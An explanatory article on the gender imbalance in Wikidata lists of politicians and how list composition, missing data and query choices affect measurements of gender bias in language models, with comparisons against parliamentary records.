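# Gender imbalance among politicians in Wikidata and its effect on bias measurements

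## How researchers take lists of politicians from Wikidata

Wikidata is a free, multilingual database of machine-readable facts about people, places and things. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that also hosts Wikipedia, runs it, and volunteers have been filling it since 2012. Researchers who test language models (the programs that produce text in chatbots such as ChatGPT) for gender or political bias often take the names for their tests from Wikidata. They often choose politicians because Wikidata lists hundreds of thousands of them and records a gender for most. Men outnumber women on these lists, often by three or four to one, so some of the difference that a test finds between male and female politicians may come from the list.

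### Items, statements and labels

Each record in Wikidata, called an item, describes one person or thing and has a number that begins with Q. OpenSanctions (2022), which maintains an open database of sanctions targets and persons of interest, pointed out that Vladimir Putin has exactly one such number, Q7747. The articles about him in every language edition of Wikipedia link to that item, and editors soon remove duplicates. Each politician therefore almost always appears only once in a list of items.

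Wikidata records facts about a person as statements. Library Carpentry's *What is Wikidata?*, a lesson for librarians, describes a statement as a triple of an item, a property and a value. Each property has a number that begins with P. A member of the German parliament might have the occupation (P106) "politician", the position held (P39) "member of the German Bundestag", the country of citizenship (P27) "Germany" and the sex or gender (P21) "female". A property can have several values, for example when a politician has changed party, and editors can add start and end dates or mark one value as preferred.

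Wikidata stores an item's names as labels, separately from its statements. Each label is the item's name in one language, and an item can have labels in many languages or only a few. Two items can share a label, so a person's item number identifies them even when their name does not.

Almost anyone can edit a Wikidata item, and automated programs called bots import facts in bulk. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers on the gaps in Wikidata and reported that few editors work across the whole database, while most keep to a handful of subjects they care about. Many items have only a few properties, and the community works out how to record things as it goes, without a formal scheme. The amount of information about a mayor or a backbencher depends a good deal on whether somebody took an interest in that country's politics.

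### Who adds the politicians

Many politicians have a Wikidata item because somebody wrote a Wikipedia article about them. Organised projects add to these, and one of the largest is EveryPolitician. Tony Bowden created it in 2015 at mySociety, a British non-profit, which paused it in 2019 because grants could not sustain the work. In *The CIA lost track of who runs the UK*, Bowden (2022) saw an advantage in keeping such data directly in Wikidata, where much of it already comes with gender, date of birth and career history. OpenSanctions launched a new EveryPolitician in February 2026 and, in its announcement *As the CIA closes The World Factbook* (2026), invited the public to correct and add information on Wikidata.

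OpenSanctions has put the size of the EveryPolitician database at more than 600,000 profiles. The database's home page, *Who is running the world?*, lists 713,993 politicians in 176,612 positions across 258 countries and territories.

According to EveryPolitician's *Methodology*, the project's maintainers map political positions before they record who held each one and when. A position such as President of Ethiopia stays the same when a new person fills it. If a politician has a Wikidata item, that item becomes the main record.

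Much of Wikidata's information about politicians is still missing, and OpenSanctions' *Wikidata contains many gaps in its political data* introduced PoliLoom, a tool for filling it in. The software searches a complete copy of Wikidata, more than 100 million entries, for politicians whose items lack basic facts. Language models then extract those facts, mostly birth dates and the dates of offices, from Wikipedia articles. A contributor sees each extracted fact beside the source text and accepts or rejects it, and accepted facts go into Wikidata. The project's talk at WikidataCon (2025), a conference of Wikidata's community, described also using these decisions as a test set for the extraction models.

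What PoliLoom can find depends partly on language. EveryPolitician's *Using PoliLoom* explains that new contributors choose the countries and languages they are confident in. Reading every article about a politician is impractical, so the software picks the three most probable languages based on the person's citizenship, the official languages of that country and the existing Wikipedia links, according to the developer's running diary, OpenSanctions' *PoliLoom*. If nothing matches, the software uses the largest Wikipedia editions.

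According to OpenSanctions, well-known politicians in countries such as the United States may have detailed entries, while those from smaller or less digitally documented countries often have incomplete ones. PoliLoom mainly adds missing data to existing items, so it affects the ratio of men to women indirectly, by changing which politicians have enough data to pass a researcher's filters.

### From query to list

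Researchers usually define a politician as anyone whose Wikidata occupation statement includes "politician". *Automated Identification of Competing Narratives in Political Discourse on Social Media* (2026) gives a simple example of this method. The researchers selected items with that occupation and German citizenship, then collected each person's party and Twitter usernames. This gave them 1,324 accounts belonging to 1,300 politicians.

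Researchers can instead select people by the offices they have held, which gives a different population. EveryPolitician counts anyone with public authority, including judges, senior officials and military commanders, whereas a candidate who never won a seat can have the occupation "politician" without holding any office. The choice of method can change the gender ratio. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, an audit of 6.5 million people, Kronk (2026) found that women make up 0.16% of military commanders, so a list that includes commanders will lean further towards men.

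In words, a typical query runs like this:

> Find every item that is a human and has the occupation "politician". For each one, give the item number, the sex or gender value, and the English, Hindi and Arabic labels. If a value is missing, leave the cell empty and keep the person.

In SPARQL, the language used to query Wikidata, every condition is compulsory unless the researcher marks it as optional. Without that mark, the query above returns only politicians who have a recorded gender and all three labels, and the results don't show how many others were left out. If the query also asks for citizenship, a politician with two citizenships appears in two rows and is counted twice unless the researcher merges them.

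Researchers then sort the politicians by gender. For *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021), researchers built a list of 250,000 politicians from most of the world's countries. Wikidata distinguished 12 values of sex or gender. The researchers removed "male organism" and "female organism", which belonged to animals that had run for election, merged "cisgender female" into "female", and grouped everyone who was neither male nor female as "other". *Quotegraph* (2025), a social network built from quotations in the news, uses the same three groups but also assigns anyone with more than one recorded gender to "other".

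Researchers also need a rule for assigning each politician a party, and these rules differ. When Wikidata does not make clear which party is current, the researchers who collected the German Twitter accounts took the first party listed without an end date on the politician's item, while the Quotegraph researchers took the last. A politician who changed parties can therefore be assigned to different parties in the two studies, even though both used the same item.

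Then the researcher fetches the politicians' names, or labels. The Copenhagen-led team requested labels in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and many politicians lacked one in at least one of these languages. When a label is missing, some researchers accept a fallback label from another language, often English. Wikidata's developers noted on Wikimedia Phabricator, their task tracker, that the query service's label function has no automatic fallback and only tries the languages listed in the query. The person writing the query therefore decides whether a Hindi list can include English names.

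The last step is to drop people with missing data. This removed few people from the Copenhagen-led team's lists, since fewer than 3% of the politicians in every language had no gender information. The data on German parliamentarians are even more complete. Haider, Cypionka and Teich (2026), in *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata*, matched all 4,325 people who spoke in the Bundestag between 1949 and 2021 to their items, and 4,324 had a sex or gender statement. Citizenship was present for 99.6%, though information on education was present for only 24%. Among all the people in Kronk's audit, 80% had a sex or gender statement and only 38% had a citizenship. The low citizenship figure is a concern because filtering by country, which removes almost no one in Germany, can remove a large part of a country's politicians where volunteers have filled in less data. Losing whole countries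 from a list also changes its share of women, since that share differs from one country to another.

Many studies then shorten the list, because sending 250,000 names to a large model in many sentences is expensive. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, began with every Wikidata entry whose occupations include "politician" and kept the people mentioned most often in a large collection of news articles. Politicians from the United States made up more than a quarter of the remaining names, so the researchers sampled again to spread the list over countries and political alignments, from far left to far right. The final list had 1,319 names, three quarters of them men. They reported that they could not also balance gender without throwing away much of the data or upsetting the other balances.

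### From list to bias measurement

A bias measurement is a number that says how differently a model treats groups, such as male and female politicians. Most list-based measurements follow one pattern. The researcher puts each name to the model, turns each output into a score, and averages the scores by group. In the simplest version the result is

bias = (average score of the women) − (average score of the men).

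The Copenhagen-led team placed a blank next to each politician's name and had the model predict the missing word. They kept the adjectives and verbs, used sentiment dictionaries to label each one positive, negative or neutral, and compared the words most strongly associated with each gender. In English, the adjectives most typical of male politicians were more often negative than those most typical of female politicians. In most of the other languages, the reverse was true.

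This design depends on the model knowing the name. A model splits "Narendra Modi" into five fragments, so its vocabulary does not show whether the full name appeared in its training data. The team assumed that it did, because every politician on the list has a Wikipedia page and nearly all the models were trained on Wikipedia. That assumption is safe for a head of government but much less so for an obscure regional deputy, since a model can train on a page once and retain little of it. It may then respond to the sound or apparent origin of the name. The team warned that names often carry information about a politician's country.

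Newer studies hold the text constant and change only the name. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used 984 politicians and about 1,000 sentence templates for each task. Each template contains enough evidence to fix the right answer whoever the person is, so any change in the model's answer comes from the name. They then scored each name against the whole list:

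δ = (s − μ) / σ

Here s is the model's score for one name in one sentence, μ is the average score of all names in that sentence, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely those scores spread. A politician's bias score is the average of δ over the sentences. The formula is meant to remove the sentence's own effect, but it also makes every score depend on which politicians are on the list.

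Suppose a model gives every man 0.6 and every woman 0.4. If half of the names are women's, the mean μ is 0.5 and the standard deviation σ is 0.1, so the standardised scores are +1 for men and −1 for women. If a fifth of the names are women's, μ rises to 0.56 and σ falls to 0.08, so men score +0.5 and women −2. The model is the same, but the standardised gap has grown from 2 to 2.5, and women are much further from the mean because most of the names are men's. Real scores also vary a lot within each gender, which makes the effect on the gap smaller, but the mean is still closer to the men's scores.

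A list's composition is the share of its politicians from each gender, country, period, party or language, and it can affect bias measurements in several ways. Unequal group sizes do not shift a plain difference of averages, but they make the smaller group's average less certain and shift scores that use the whole list as their baseline. The groups can also differ in other attributes, which is called confounding. In the 1,319-name list, 90% of the far-right politicians were men, so a model that scored far-right politicians lower regardless of gender would still give men a lower average. Missing names can affect comparisons between languages. If a study drops a politician without a Hindi label from the Hindi list but keeps them in the English one, a difference between the Hindi and English results can come from the different people on the lists.

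## How many men and women the lists contain

*Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* gives the numbers of men and women on its list of 250,000 politicians separately for each of seven languages. The list includes only politicians with a recorded date of birth before 2001. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts and leave out the 66 or 67 people in each language who have another recorded gender.

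| Language of the names | Men | Women | Men per woman | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 206,526 | 44,962 | 4.59 | 17.9% |
| Chinese | 207,713 | 45,683 | 4.55 | 18.0% |
| English | 206,493 | 44,703 | 4.62 | 17.8% |
| French | 233,598 | 53,437 | 4.37 | 18.6% |
| Hindi | 206,778 | 44,958 | 4.60 | 17.9% |
| Russian | 208,982 | 45,277 | 4.62 | 17.8% |
| Spanish | 226,492 | 50,888 | 4.45 | 18.3% |

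The team loosely rounded the average ratio to 4:1, but its counts average 4.5 men per woman. At exactly 4:1, women would make up 20% of a list. The English list would reach that share if women replaced about 5,500 of its men.

The French and Spanish lists are longer than the others and have a slightly smaller share of men. The French list has 35,839 more men and women than the English one, and women account for 8,734 (24%) of the difference. The gender ratio among politicians who appear in one language but not another therefore differs from that of the rest of the list, though this changes the overall ratio only slightly.

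### People with no recorded gender

Leaving out politicians with no recorded gender can't have changed these ratios much, because they made up less than 3% of the politicians in every language. Even if the English list had lost the full 3%, the true ratio would be between 3.9 men per woman (if all those left out were women) and 4.8 (if all were men).

Gender is missing far more often in Wikidata as a whole, according to Kronk's audit. Kronk downloaded the records of 6,505,428 people on 6 August 2026 with the SPARQL query engine QLever, and 5,222,308 of them (80.28%) had a sex or gender statement. Of these, 71.27% were male, 28.71% were female and 0.02% had another value.

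The share of women is quite uncertain because the remaining fifth of people in the audit have no gender statement. Women would make up 23.0% of everyone in the audit if none of these people were women, and 42.8% if all of them were. The true share is surely well inside that range, but its position depends on why the statements are missing.

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. If values are missing completely at random, the people with a recorded gender are a fair sample of everyone. If they are missing at random, a weaker condition, the gaps depend only on other recorded facts, such as a person's birth year or the number of Wikipedia articles about them, and a researcher can use those facts to correct for the gaps. In the third case, the gaps depend on the missing value itself, for example if editors skipped the gender statement more often for women than for equally prominent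 men. A researcher cannot fully correct for these gaps using the recorded data alone.

Kronk began with Little's test, which compares the recorded facts of people who are missing different data. If the data were missing purely by chance, those facts would look alike on average. The test rejected pure chance for every property Kronk examined, including gender (p < 0.0001). With millions of records, even a trivial pattern would give that result, so the test doesn't show how strong the pattern is.

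Kronk then sampled 200,000 people at random and fitted logistic regressions to estimate how much each recorded fact changes the odds that a statement is missing. The predictors included the number of Wikipedia articles about the person, a citizenship outside the Global South and a birth year after 1900. The results suggested the weaker kind of randomness for gender, citizenship and occupation, but for ethnic group and sexual orientation they suggested that the gaps depended on the missing values. Kronk acknowledged that such regressions cannot establish which pattern holds, because that would require knowing the missing values.

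About 19% of the people in Wikidata had no recorded gender in June 2024. Martel and Villeneuve, in *Using Wikidata to Quantify the Gender Gap in Biographical Resources*, saw no reason to think that the rest were unrepresentative. Kronk's tests make that assumption hard to defend for Wikidata as a whole, but it matters much less for lists of politicians.

### People missing from the audit

Kronk's audit covers about 60% of the people in Wikidata. A query in *Exploring Wikidata Through Queries*, a set of course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, returned 10,298,074 people, although it may have counted some of them twice. For *WikiBias*, Stranisci, Lai and colleagues extracted 10.8 million people from a complete copy of the database.

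The audit may have left out people who have no English label in Wikidata. Everyone in it has an English label, which is what one would expect if the query required one, while only 68.2% have a German label and 62.5% a French one. If it did, Kronk's 28.71% covers only people with an English label, and the share among everyone could be somewhat higher or lower.

Kronk does not give a figure for politicians. In the audit, women are 10.1% of mathematicians, 14.8% of computer scientists and 50.15% of opera singers. Kronk also divides each group's share by a benchmark, which is 50% for women, and calls any result below 0.5 severe. Women overall score 0.57, above that threshold. Women's 18% share of the Copenhagen-led team's lists would score 0.36, although parity is a demanding benchmark for a profession that excluded women for most of its history.

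### Why the published shares differ

Published figures for women's share of the people in Wikidata range from 14% to 29%. Much of the spread comes from differences in which people are included in the total. For example, in *Gender Gap Through Time and Space*, Klein and Konieczny (2015) found 2,561,999 people in Wikidata in October 2014, of whom 13.9% were women. About a tenth had no recorded gender, and excluding them raised the share to 15.6%, the figure people usually quote for 2015.

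In June 2024, Martel and Villeneuve counted 20.9% women, 60.3% men and 0.09% people of other genders. These are percentages of everyone, including people with no recorded gender. Among people with a recorded gender, 25.7% were women. The table shows both calculations, along with the June 2024 figure for English Wikipedia from Humaniki, a dashboard that tracks the gender of people covered in Wikimedia projects.

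| Date | People counted | Women among everyone | Women among people with a recorded gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 2.6 million in Wikidata | 13.9% | 15.6% |
| June 2024 | more than 10 million in Wikidata | 20.9% | 25.7% |
| August 2026 | 6.5 million in Wikidata | 23.0% | 28.7% |
| June 2024 | 2.0 million in English Wikipedia | 19.8% | 19.8% |

Women's share of people in Wikidata grew by ten points between 2014 and 2024, on a like-for-like comparison. The 15.6% for 2014 and the 19.8% for 2024 are only four points apart, but the first figure covers everyone in Wikidata with a recorded gender, and the second covers people with an article in English Wikipedia.

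The gap between the two denominators has also widened. In 2014, 89.4% of people in Wikidata had a recorded gender and 99% had an article in some edition of Wikipedia. The number of people has since roughly quadrupled, and the share with a recorded gender has fallen to about 81%. Much of this fall is probably due to bulk imports from other databases, which can create an item from little more than a name and an identifier. Nearly everyone with an English Wikipedia article has a recorded gender, so both columns show the same figure for that group.

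*Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021) puts the share of women at just under 22%, which fits the trend among people with a recorded gender. The 2026 result is more than six points higher, although Kronk calls it a close match. The share rose from 25.7% in June 2024 to 28.7% in August 2026, about 1.4 points a year, compared with about one point a year in the previous decade. Some of this faster growth may be real, and some may come from the people missing from Kronk's audit.

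### New entries and older ones

The share of women rises slowly because each year's additions join a much larger stock of older entries. *Presenting the Wikidata Human Gender Indicators*, from GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, reports that 232,357 of English Wikipedia's 1,406,482 biographies were of women on 9 October 2016, or 16.52%. By June 2024, the count was 398,298 of 2,006,964. Women account for 27.6% of the net growth between those dates, but their overall share rose by only 3.3 points.

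A researcher who downloads a new list of politicians each year should likewise expect the share of women to rise slowly, even if the query stays the same. If two studies from different years report slightly different bias for the same model, changes in the list may explain part of the difference. Saving the list with its download date lets others check this.

### Period, country and year of birth

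The ratio of men to women varies much more with the period a list covers. Martel and Villeneuve looked at 80 reference works whose entries are linked to Wikidata items. In the Biographical Directory of the United States Congress, which goes back to 1774, 3% of the biographies were of women, or about 32 men per woman.

Haider and colleagues found that women made up 20.6% of the people who spoke in the German Bundestag between 1949 and 2021. Women's share of the speeches rose from 5% in the first legislative period to nearly 40% in the eighteenth, which ran from 2013 to 2017. Shares of speeches don't translate directly into numbers of people, but the rise shows how much change a single ratio for seven decades can hide.

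Lists of people who held office recently are even less male. *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026) covers 793 politicians, whose names came from Wikipedia lists and official cabinet websites. Most were members of the national cabinets of the 27 EU countries, and the rest were other political leaders and lead candidates for the 2019 European election. The list had 226 women (28.5%) and 567 men.

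Women's share also varies with year of birth. According to Humaniki figures reported by the University of Texas Libraries, 23% of biographies of people born in 1963 are about women, compared with 29% for people born in 1983. Klein and Konieczny found that women's share was lowest for people born around 1800 and has grown since. The exponential curve they fitted to the share by year of birth reached 50% in 2034, though they expected the growth to level off.

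These figures cover people of all occupations, and politicians may well follow a different pattern. In Klein and Konieczny's ranking of countries by the share of women in Wikidata, South Korea came second in the world, at 34%, but it came 117th in the World Economic Forum's index of gender equality, which includes political power. To explain high rankings like this one, they checked biographies from several Wikipedia editions for words such as "actor", "player" or "singer" near the beginning, and women's biographies were significantly more likely to contain them. A country with many famous actresses and singers can therefore have a high share of women overall but few female politicians.

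Splitting a list by both country and birth decade also leaves out many people. In Klein and Konieczny's dataset, only 951,101 people, a little over a third of the total, had a recorded gender, a date of birth and enough information to place them in a culture.

The measured bias doesn't necessarily change when the ratio of men to women does. The Copenhagen-led team analyzed politicians born before and after the baby boom separately and found no significant patterns, although the share of women very probably differs between the two groups. That is mildly reassuring about the team's results, but a split into two broad groups could miss a change between, say, the politicians of the 1950s and those of the 2010s.

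### Gender and origin together

Stranisci and colleagues studied how the underrepresentation of women combines with that of people from outside the West. They chose writers because literature shapes how readers see other cultures. Of 273,130 writers in Wikidata, 105,951 had an English Wikipedia page, and 93,175 of those also had a recorded gender.

The researchers called a writer "Transnational" if the person came from a former colony with a low human development score or a passport that gives easy entry to few countries, or belonged to an ethnic minority in a Western country. They left out people born before certain dates to avoid including the children of European colonists. The rule still misclassifies some writers, such as Italo Calvino, who counts as Transnational because he was born in Cuba.

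Women made up 28% of these writers, Transnational people 14%, and Transnational women about 4%. Multiplying the first two shares gives almost the same figure as the third, so women seem to be about as scarce among Transnational writers as among Western ones.

Kronk found a larger gap for Wikidata as a whole. Women from outside Western Europe and North America had a disparity ratio of 0.11, meaning that their share was about a ninth of the benchmark. The audit's other figures suggest a ratio of 0.31. People from outside those regions hold about 47% of the recorded citizenships, and if 28.7% of them are women, these women make up 13.5% of the people with a recorded citizenship. Their expected share, based on the world's population, is about 43%. Kronk's ratio is probably lower because it counts the 62% of people with no recorded citizenship in the denominator, which reduces every group's share.

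These figures apply only partly to politicians. The writers in *WikiBias* include politicians such as Ronald Reagan and Hillary Clinton, because Wikidata often lists "writer" as an occupation for anyone who has published a book. But politicians also get into Wikidata in other ways, such as through imported lists of members of parliament, which include everyone who held a seat. Women from countries outside the West are less likely to be missing if their country has such a list.

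*WikiBias* is also relevant to projects that fill gaps in Wikidata with facts from Wikipedia, as PoliLoom does. Stranisci and colleagues used language software to extract links between writers and other people, such as marriages and collaborations, from English Wikipedia. This raised the share of writers with at least one such link from 30% to 83% among Western women and from 27% to 81% among Western men. Yet Western women's share of all the links fell from 25.6% to 20.5%, because the software found an average of 33 links for each Western man and 24 for each Western woman. A researcher who kept everyone with at least one recorded fact would therefore lose few women, but keeping only the people with the most facts would produce a more male list.

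## How the lists compare with official records

Women make up about 18% of the politicians on the longest Wikidata lists, partly because few women held political office until recently. Volunteers may also have added men more readily than women. Official records help separate these two causes, because a parliament's register includes everyone who held a seat, however obscure.

The usual benchmark comes from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments. According to its *Women in parliament in 2025*, women held 27.5% of parliamentary seats worldwide on 1 January 2026, up from 27.2% a year earlier. The share was slightly higher in upper chambers (27.8%) than in lower or single ones (27.4%). It differs far more between regions, and has risen in all of them since 1995.

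| Region | Women's share of seats, 1995 | Women's share of seats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 11.3% | 27.5% |
| Americas | 12.7% | 35.6% |
| Europe | 13.2% | 32.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| Pacific | 6.3% | 24.2% |
| Asia | 13.2% | 22.2% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4.3% | 16.2% |

The benchmark also depends on the office. UN Women reports that women are 22.4% of cabinet ministers, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that they are 19.9% of speakers of parliament. A list made up mostly of ministers should therefore have a smaller share of women than a list of ordinary members of parliament. The Wikidata occupation "politician" covers both groups, along with mayors, councillors and losing candidates, and no single official register includes all of these people.

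Women make up 18% of the English list in the Copenhagen-led study, compared with the benchmark of 27.5%. The benchmark is a likelier reason for this gap than omission, because it describes the people who held seats on one day in 2026, while the list also includes politicians who died long ago. If the list included every man it should and women ought to make up 27.5% of it, about 33,600 women would be missing. Volunteers would have had to leave out 43% of the women who belonged on the list and none of the men, which is hard to believe.

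### Why a complete list can have few women

In an imaginary country, 300 new people enter parliament every twenty years, and Wikidata has an item for each of them.

| Period of entry | New members | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1965 | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| 1966–1985 | 300 | 21 | 7% |
| 1986–2005 | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| 2006–2025 | 300 | 84 | 28% |
| All periods | 1,200 | 159 | 13% |

Women make up 28% of the newest members but 13% of the whole list, even though the list is complete. The overall share is the average of the four periods' shares, weighted by the number of people who entered in each, so the low shares of the early decades reduce it.

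Gaps in the list can raise the share of women. If volunteers had added only half the members from the first two periods, the list would have 900 people, 144 of them women, or 16%. If they had also overlooked one in eight of those women, it would have 126 women among 882 people, or 14.3%. The list would still look better balanced than the complete one, even though volunteers had neglected women.

The British House of Commons is a real and more extreme case. Andrew Gray of University College London spent several years indexing its members in Wikidata. In *Wikidata, British Politicians and the History of Parliament Trust*, Gray (2018) reported that the index covered about 28,400 people. It included everyone in the published volumes of the History of Parliament, a scholarly collection of biographies that goes back to the Middle Ages. Matching those volumes to Wikidata items involved 21,427 entries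 for 17,954 people.

In July 2018, The Pudding's *Women in Parliament* counted 490 women who had won a seat since 1918, when women could first stand, including 209 who were then sitting. Women therefore made up about 1.7% of Gray's index and 32% of the sitting House. Any members missing from before 1918 must be men, so adding them would further lower the share of women in the index.

Much of the change is very recent. Women first passed 5% of MPs in 1987 and reached 40% by 2024, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. *Progress to date*, by the campaign group Centenary Action, lists 695 women who have ever won a seat in the Commons, of whom 265 (38%) are current members.

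The long Wikidata lists have a much higher share of women than Gray's index, presumably because most of the people on them lived in the last hundred years. Ripoll and colleagues reviewed research on gaps in Wikidata and found only one study of whether the database favours recent people. The study found that it does, and attributed the bias either to readers looking up recent people more often or to Wikidata inheriting it from Wikipedia.

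### Checking the lists against parliamentary records

A direct test is to count how many people on an independent list of all seat holders appear in the volunteers' data. In *The Comparative Legislators Database*, Göbel and Munzert (2021) downloaded Wikipedia's lists of members for parliaments in Europe and North America, followed the links to each member's article, and used the article to find the Wikidata item. They then compared their German and British data with datasets that other researchers had coded by hand from official records. Their database contained 99.9% of the German legislators in those datasets and 99.1% of the British ones.

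Göbel and Munzert do not split these figures by gender. Because fewer than one legislator in a hundred is missing, omitting women could have changed the ratio only slightly, except in decades when women held very few seats. Haider and colleagues found a Wikidata item for every speaker in the Bundestag, which also suggests that omissions have little effect on the ratio. Both results come from rich countries with long-running parliamentary archives, and they don't show how complete Wikidata is for a country whose politicians few volunteers write about.

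Missing details were a bigger problem than missing people, and they affected men more. Among British legislators, place of birth was missing for 71% of the men and 20% of the women. In the United States House of Representatives, a portrait was missing for 29% of the men and 1% of the women. Men are more likely to have served long ago, and older records are less complete.

Filtering a list can change its balance of men and women. A researcher who kept only British legislators with a recorded birthplace would keep 80% of the women and 29% of the men. This would multiply the number of women for each man by 2.7, so a list with nine men for each woman would end up with about 3.3. Stranisci and colleagues' data on writers suggested that keeping only the people with the most links to others would instead favour men. Which gender a filter favours depends on the detail it requires, so a researcher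 has to count men and women before and after every step.

### Members of the European Parliament

In *Using the Web of Data to Study Gender Differences in Online Knowledge Sources*, Hollink, van Aggelen and van Ossenbruggen (2018) studied 3,662 past and current Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), 969 women and 2,693 men. They counted each member's articles in 23 language editions of Wikipedia and statements in Wikidata. They also had official data on speeches and committee chairs as a measure of prominence independent of Wikipedia.

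Women make up 26.5% of this list. In the researchers' 2017 breakdown by country, 259 of 700 MEPs were women, or 37%. The list's share is more than ten points lower because it also includes former members. The gap is this large even though the European Parliament held its first direct elections only in 1979.

The researchers found little sign that editors neglected the women. The median woman had articles in five editions and the median man in four. Men had the higher average, 6.4 against 5.9, because a small number of very famous men have articles in almost every edition. An earlier study of Wikipedia biographies in general concluded that women must be more notable than men to get an article, but among the MEPs who spoke least or never chaired a committee, women had slightly more articles than men. The most active women and men did not differ significantly.

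Ten editions covered a larger share of the women than of the men, and thirteen did the reverse. Those ten tended to come from countries that sent more women to the Parliament, such as Sweden and Finland.

Women and men both had a median of 20 statements in Wikidata, but the statements covered different things. A place of death appears for 13% of the men and 5% of the women, and a Twitter username for 9% of the men and 15% of the women. Hollink and colleagues attribute these differences to age and nationality, as the men had served earlier on average and more of the women came from northern and western Europe.

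The researchers took the MEPs' genders from Wikidata itself, so their study is better evidence of how fully editors covered each member than of whether any members lack items. MEPs are also fairly prominent, so the results may not hold for town councillors.

### Comparisons with other professions

Zhang and Terveen asked the same question about Wikidata as a whole, using a copy of the database from October 2019. They kept the 141,562 people who had United States citizenship, a birth date since 1950, and a recorded gender and occupation. For real-world figures, they used official employment statistics and lists of award winners from professional societies. The awards matter because people are included in Wikidata for being notable, and the notable members of a profession may not resemble the rest.

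Matching occupations was difficult, since the official category for athletes and coaches alone corresponded to 42 occupations in Wikidata. In the end the researchers compared five academic fields: chemistry, computer science, economics, psychology and sociology. Women's share in Wikidata was well below their share of the workforce and close to their share of the award winners. The difference between Wikidata and the awards was not significant (p = 0.414), though a test on five pairs of numbers could easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers also checked whether each award winner had a Wikidata item. Women were more likely than men to have one in four of the five fields, but the difference was not significant in any field.

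They did find that volunteers favour some professions dominated by men. American football player was among the most common occupations for almost every group of birth years, and 99.8% of these players were men. This helps explain why women are so scarce in Wikidata overall, but it cannot affect a list of only politicians. In this American sample, 23% of the politicians, all born since 1950, were women, compared with 3% of members of Congress since 1774.

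Ripoll and colleagues call a gap intrinsic when editors cause it and neither the real world nor the sources can explain it. They class the gender gap as mostly extrinsic, and suggest that some extrinsic gaps, such as the scarcity of female MEPs from some countries, may not be gaps at all. They treat the extra detail on Western artists as intrinsic, because the differences in artists' numbers and notability are too small to explain it. Their conclusion on gender relies heavily on Hollink and colleagues and on Zhang and Terveen, so it adds less independent support than a review of 45 papers might suggest.

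Wikidata editors draw on sources that include few women. Martel and Villeneuve (2026), in *Cartographier le fossé des genres dans les ressources biographiques*, found that women were 11.2% of the people in 101 biographical dictionaries, encyclopedias and similar works linked to Wikidata. A volunteer who imports one of these works copies its selection of people, so the resulting gap comes from the source rather than from politics or the volunteer's own preferences.

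Patel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Gender Completeness in Wikipedia*, studied politicians with a method that ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist tags some lions, returns later to catch more, and estimates the population from the share of the second catch that already has tags. In the study, each week was treated as a trip and each article edited that week as a catch. If many articles turn up only once over the years, many others have probably never turned up. Patel and colleagues had 1,513 women and 6,568 men, and estimated that these were 95.5% and 95.8% of the totals.

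The near-equality is only weak evidence that editors treat the two genders alike. Missing politicians have no articles to edit, so the method has to infer them from the politicians whose articles rarely change. The researchers also used software to guess gender from first names, and it could not classify 15% of the politicians.

### A coverage gap that reversed

A study of American biology professors shows that editors can change the ratio. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar compiled a census of 2,104 women and 3,721 men with tenured or tenure-track posts at 146 research universities in 2024. According to Women in Academia Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have...* (2026), 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had an article. Women were significantly less likely than men to have one until 2018, and the gap reversed in 2022.

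Seniority does not explain the result. Women were 47% of the assistant professors but only 30% of the full professors, who are much more likely to have an article. The gap was wider among full professors alone, where 19.4% of the women and 12.7% of the men had an article.

The researchers attribute much of the change to organised editing. Bayer and Czarking0 report in *Women in blue?* that members of Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes biographies of women, created 78 of the 163 women's articles from 2015 or later. The women with articles also had fewer publications and citations than the men who had them. By contrast, PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* reports that earlier studies in sociology, economics and physics had found men about twice as likely as women to have an article.

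None of this is about politicians. The same change is unlikely among national legislators, because nearly all of them already have items in the countries that researchers have checked. Campaigns could have more effect among mayors, regional deputies and candidates, where volunteers still choose whom to add. If a campaign added items for the missing women in one of these groups, the share of women on a researcher's list would rise even though the group itself had not changed.

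### What share an editor might expect

In *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (2025), Wikipedia contributor Yaron Koren argued that the right share of women depends on how selective an encyclopedia is. Koren used lists of essential articles that Wikipedia's editors maintain. Women were 8.2% of the 110 people on one short list, 10.2% of the 1,955 on a longer one and 16.8% of the 14,645 on the longest. A list of all 117 billion people who have ever lived would be about half women.

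Koren interpolated by adding five percentage points for each tenfold increase in list length. That gives about 25% women for an encyclopedia with around a million biographies, compared with 19% or 20% in English Wikipedia, which has two million. The 25% is a guess, and Koren calls the exercise "rather pseudo-scientific". Wikipedia's editors also compiled the lists used for the estimate, so any bias in their judgement carries over into it.

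Women make up a smaller share of ministers and speakers than of ordinary members of parliament, so a list of heads of government should have a lower share of women than a list of everyone who has sat in a parliament over the same years.

### Which population a list should match

A researcher studying how a model describes past politicians needs a list of everyone who held office, and a low share of women on that list is accurate. Gray's index is the right kind of benchmark for Britain, and balancing it by gender would misrepresent who sat in the Commons.

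A list used to study today's politicians should match the people now in office. *The Global Legislators Database* (Carnes et al., 2025) describes a dataset with the party, gender, age, education and earlier occupation of nearly 20,000 national legislators in 97 democracies. With it, a researcher could match the list to each country's share of women instead of relying on the world average of 27.5%.

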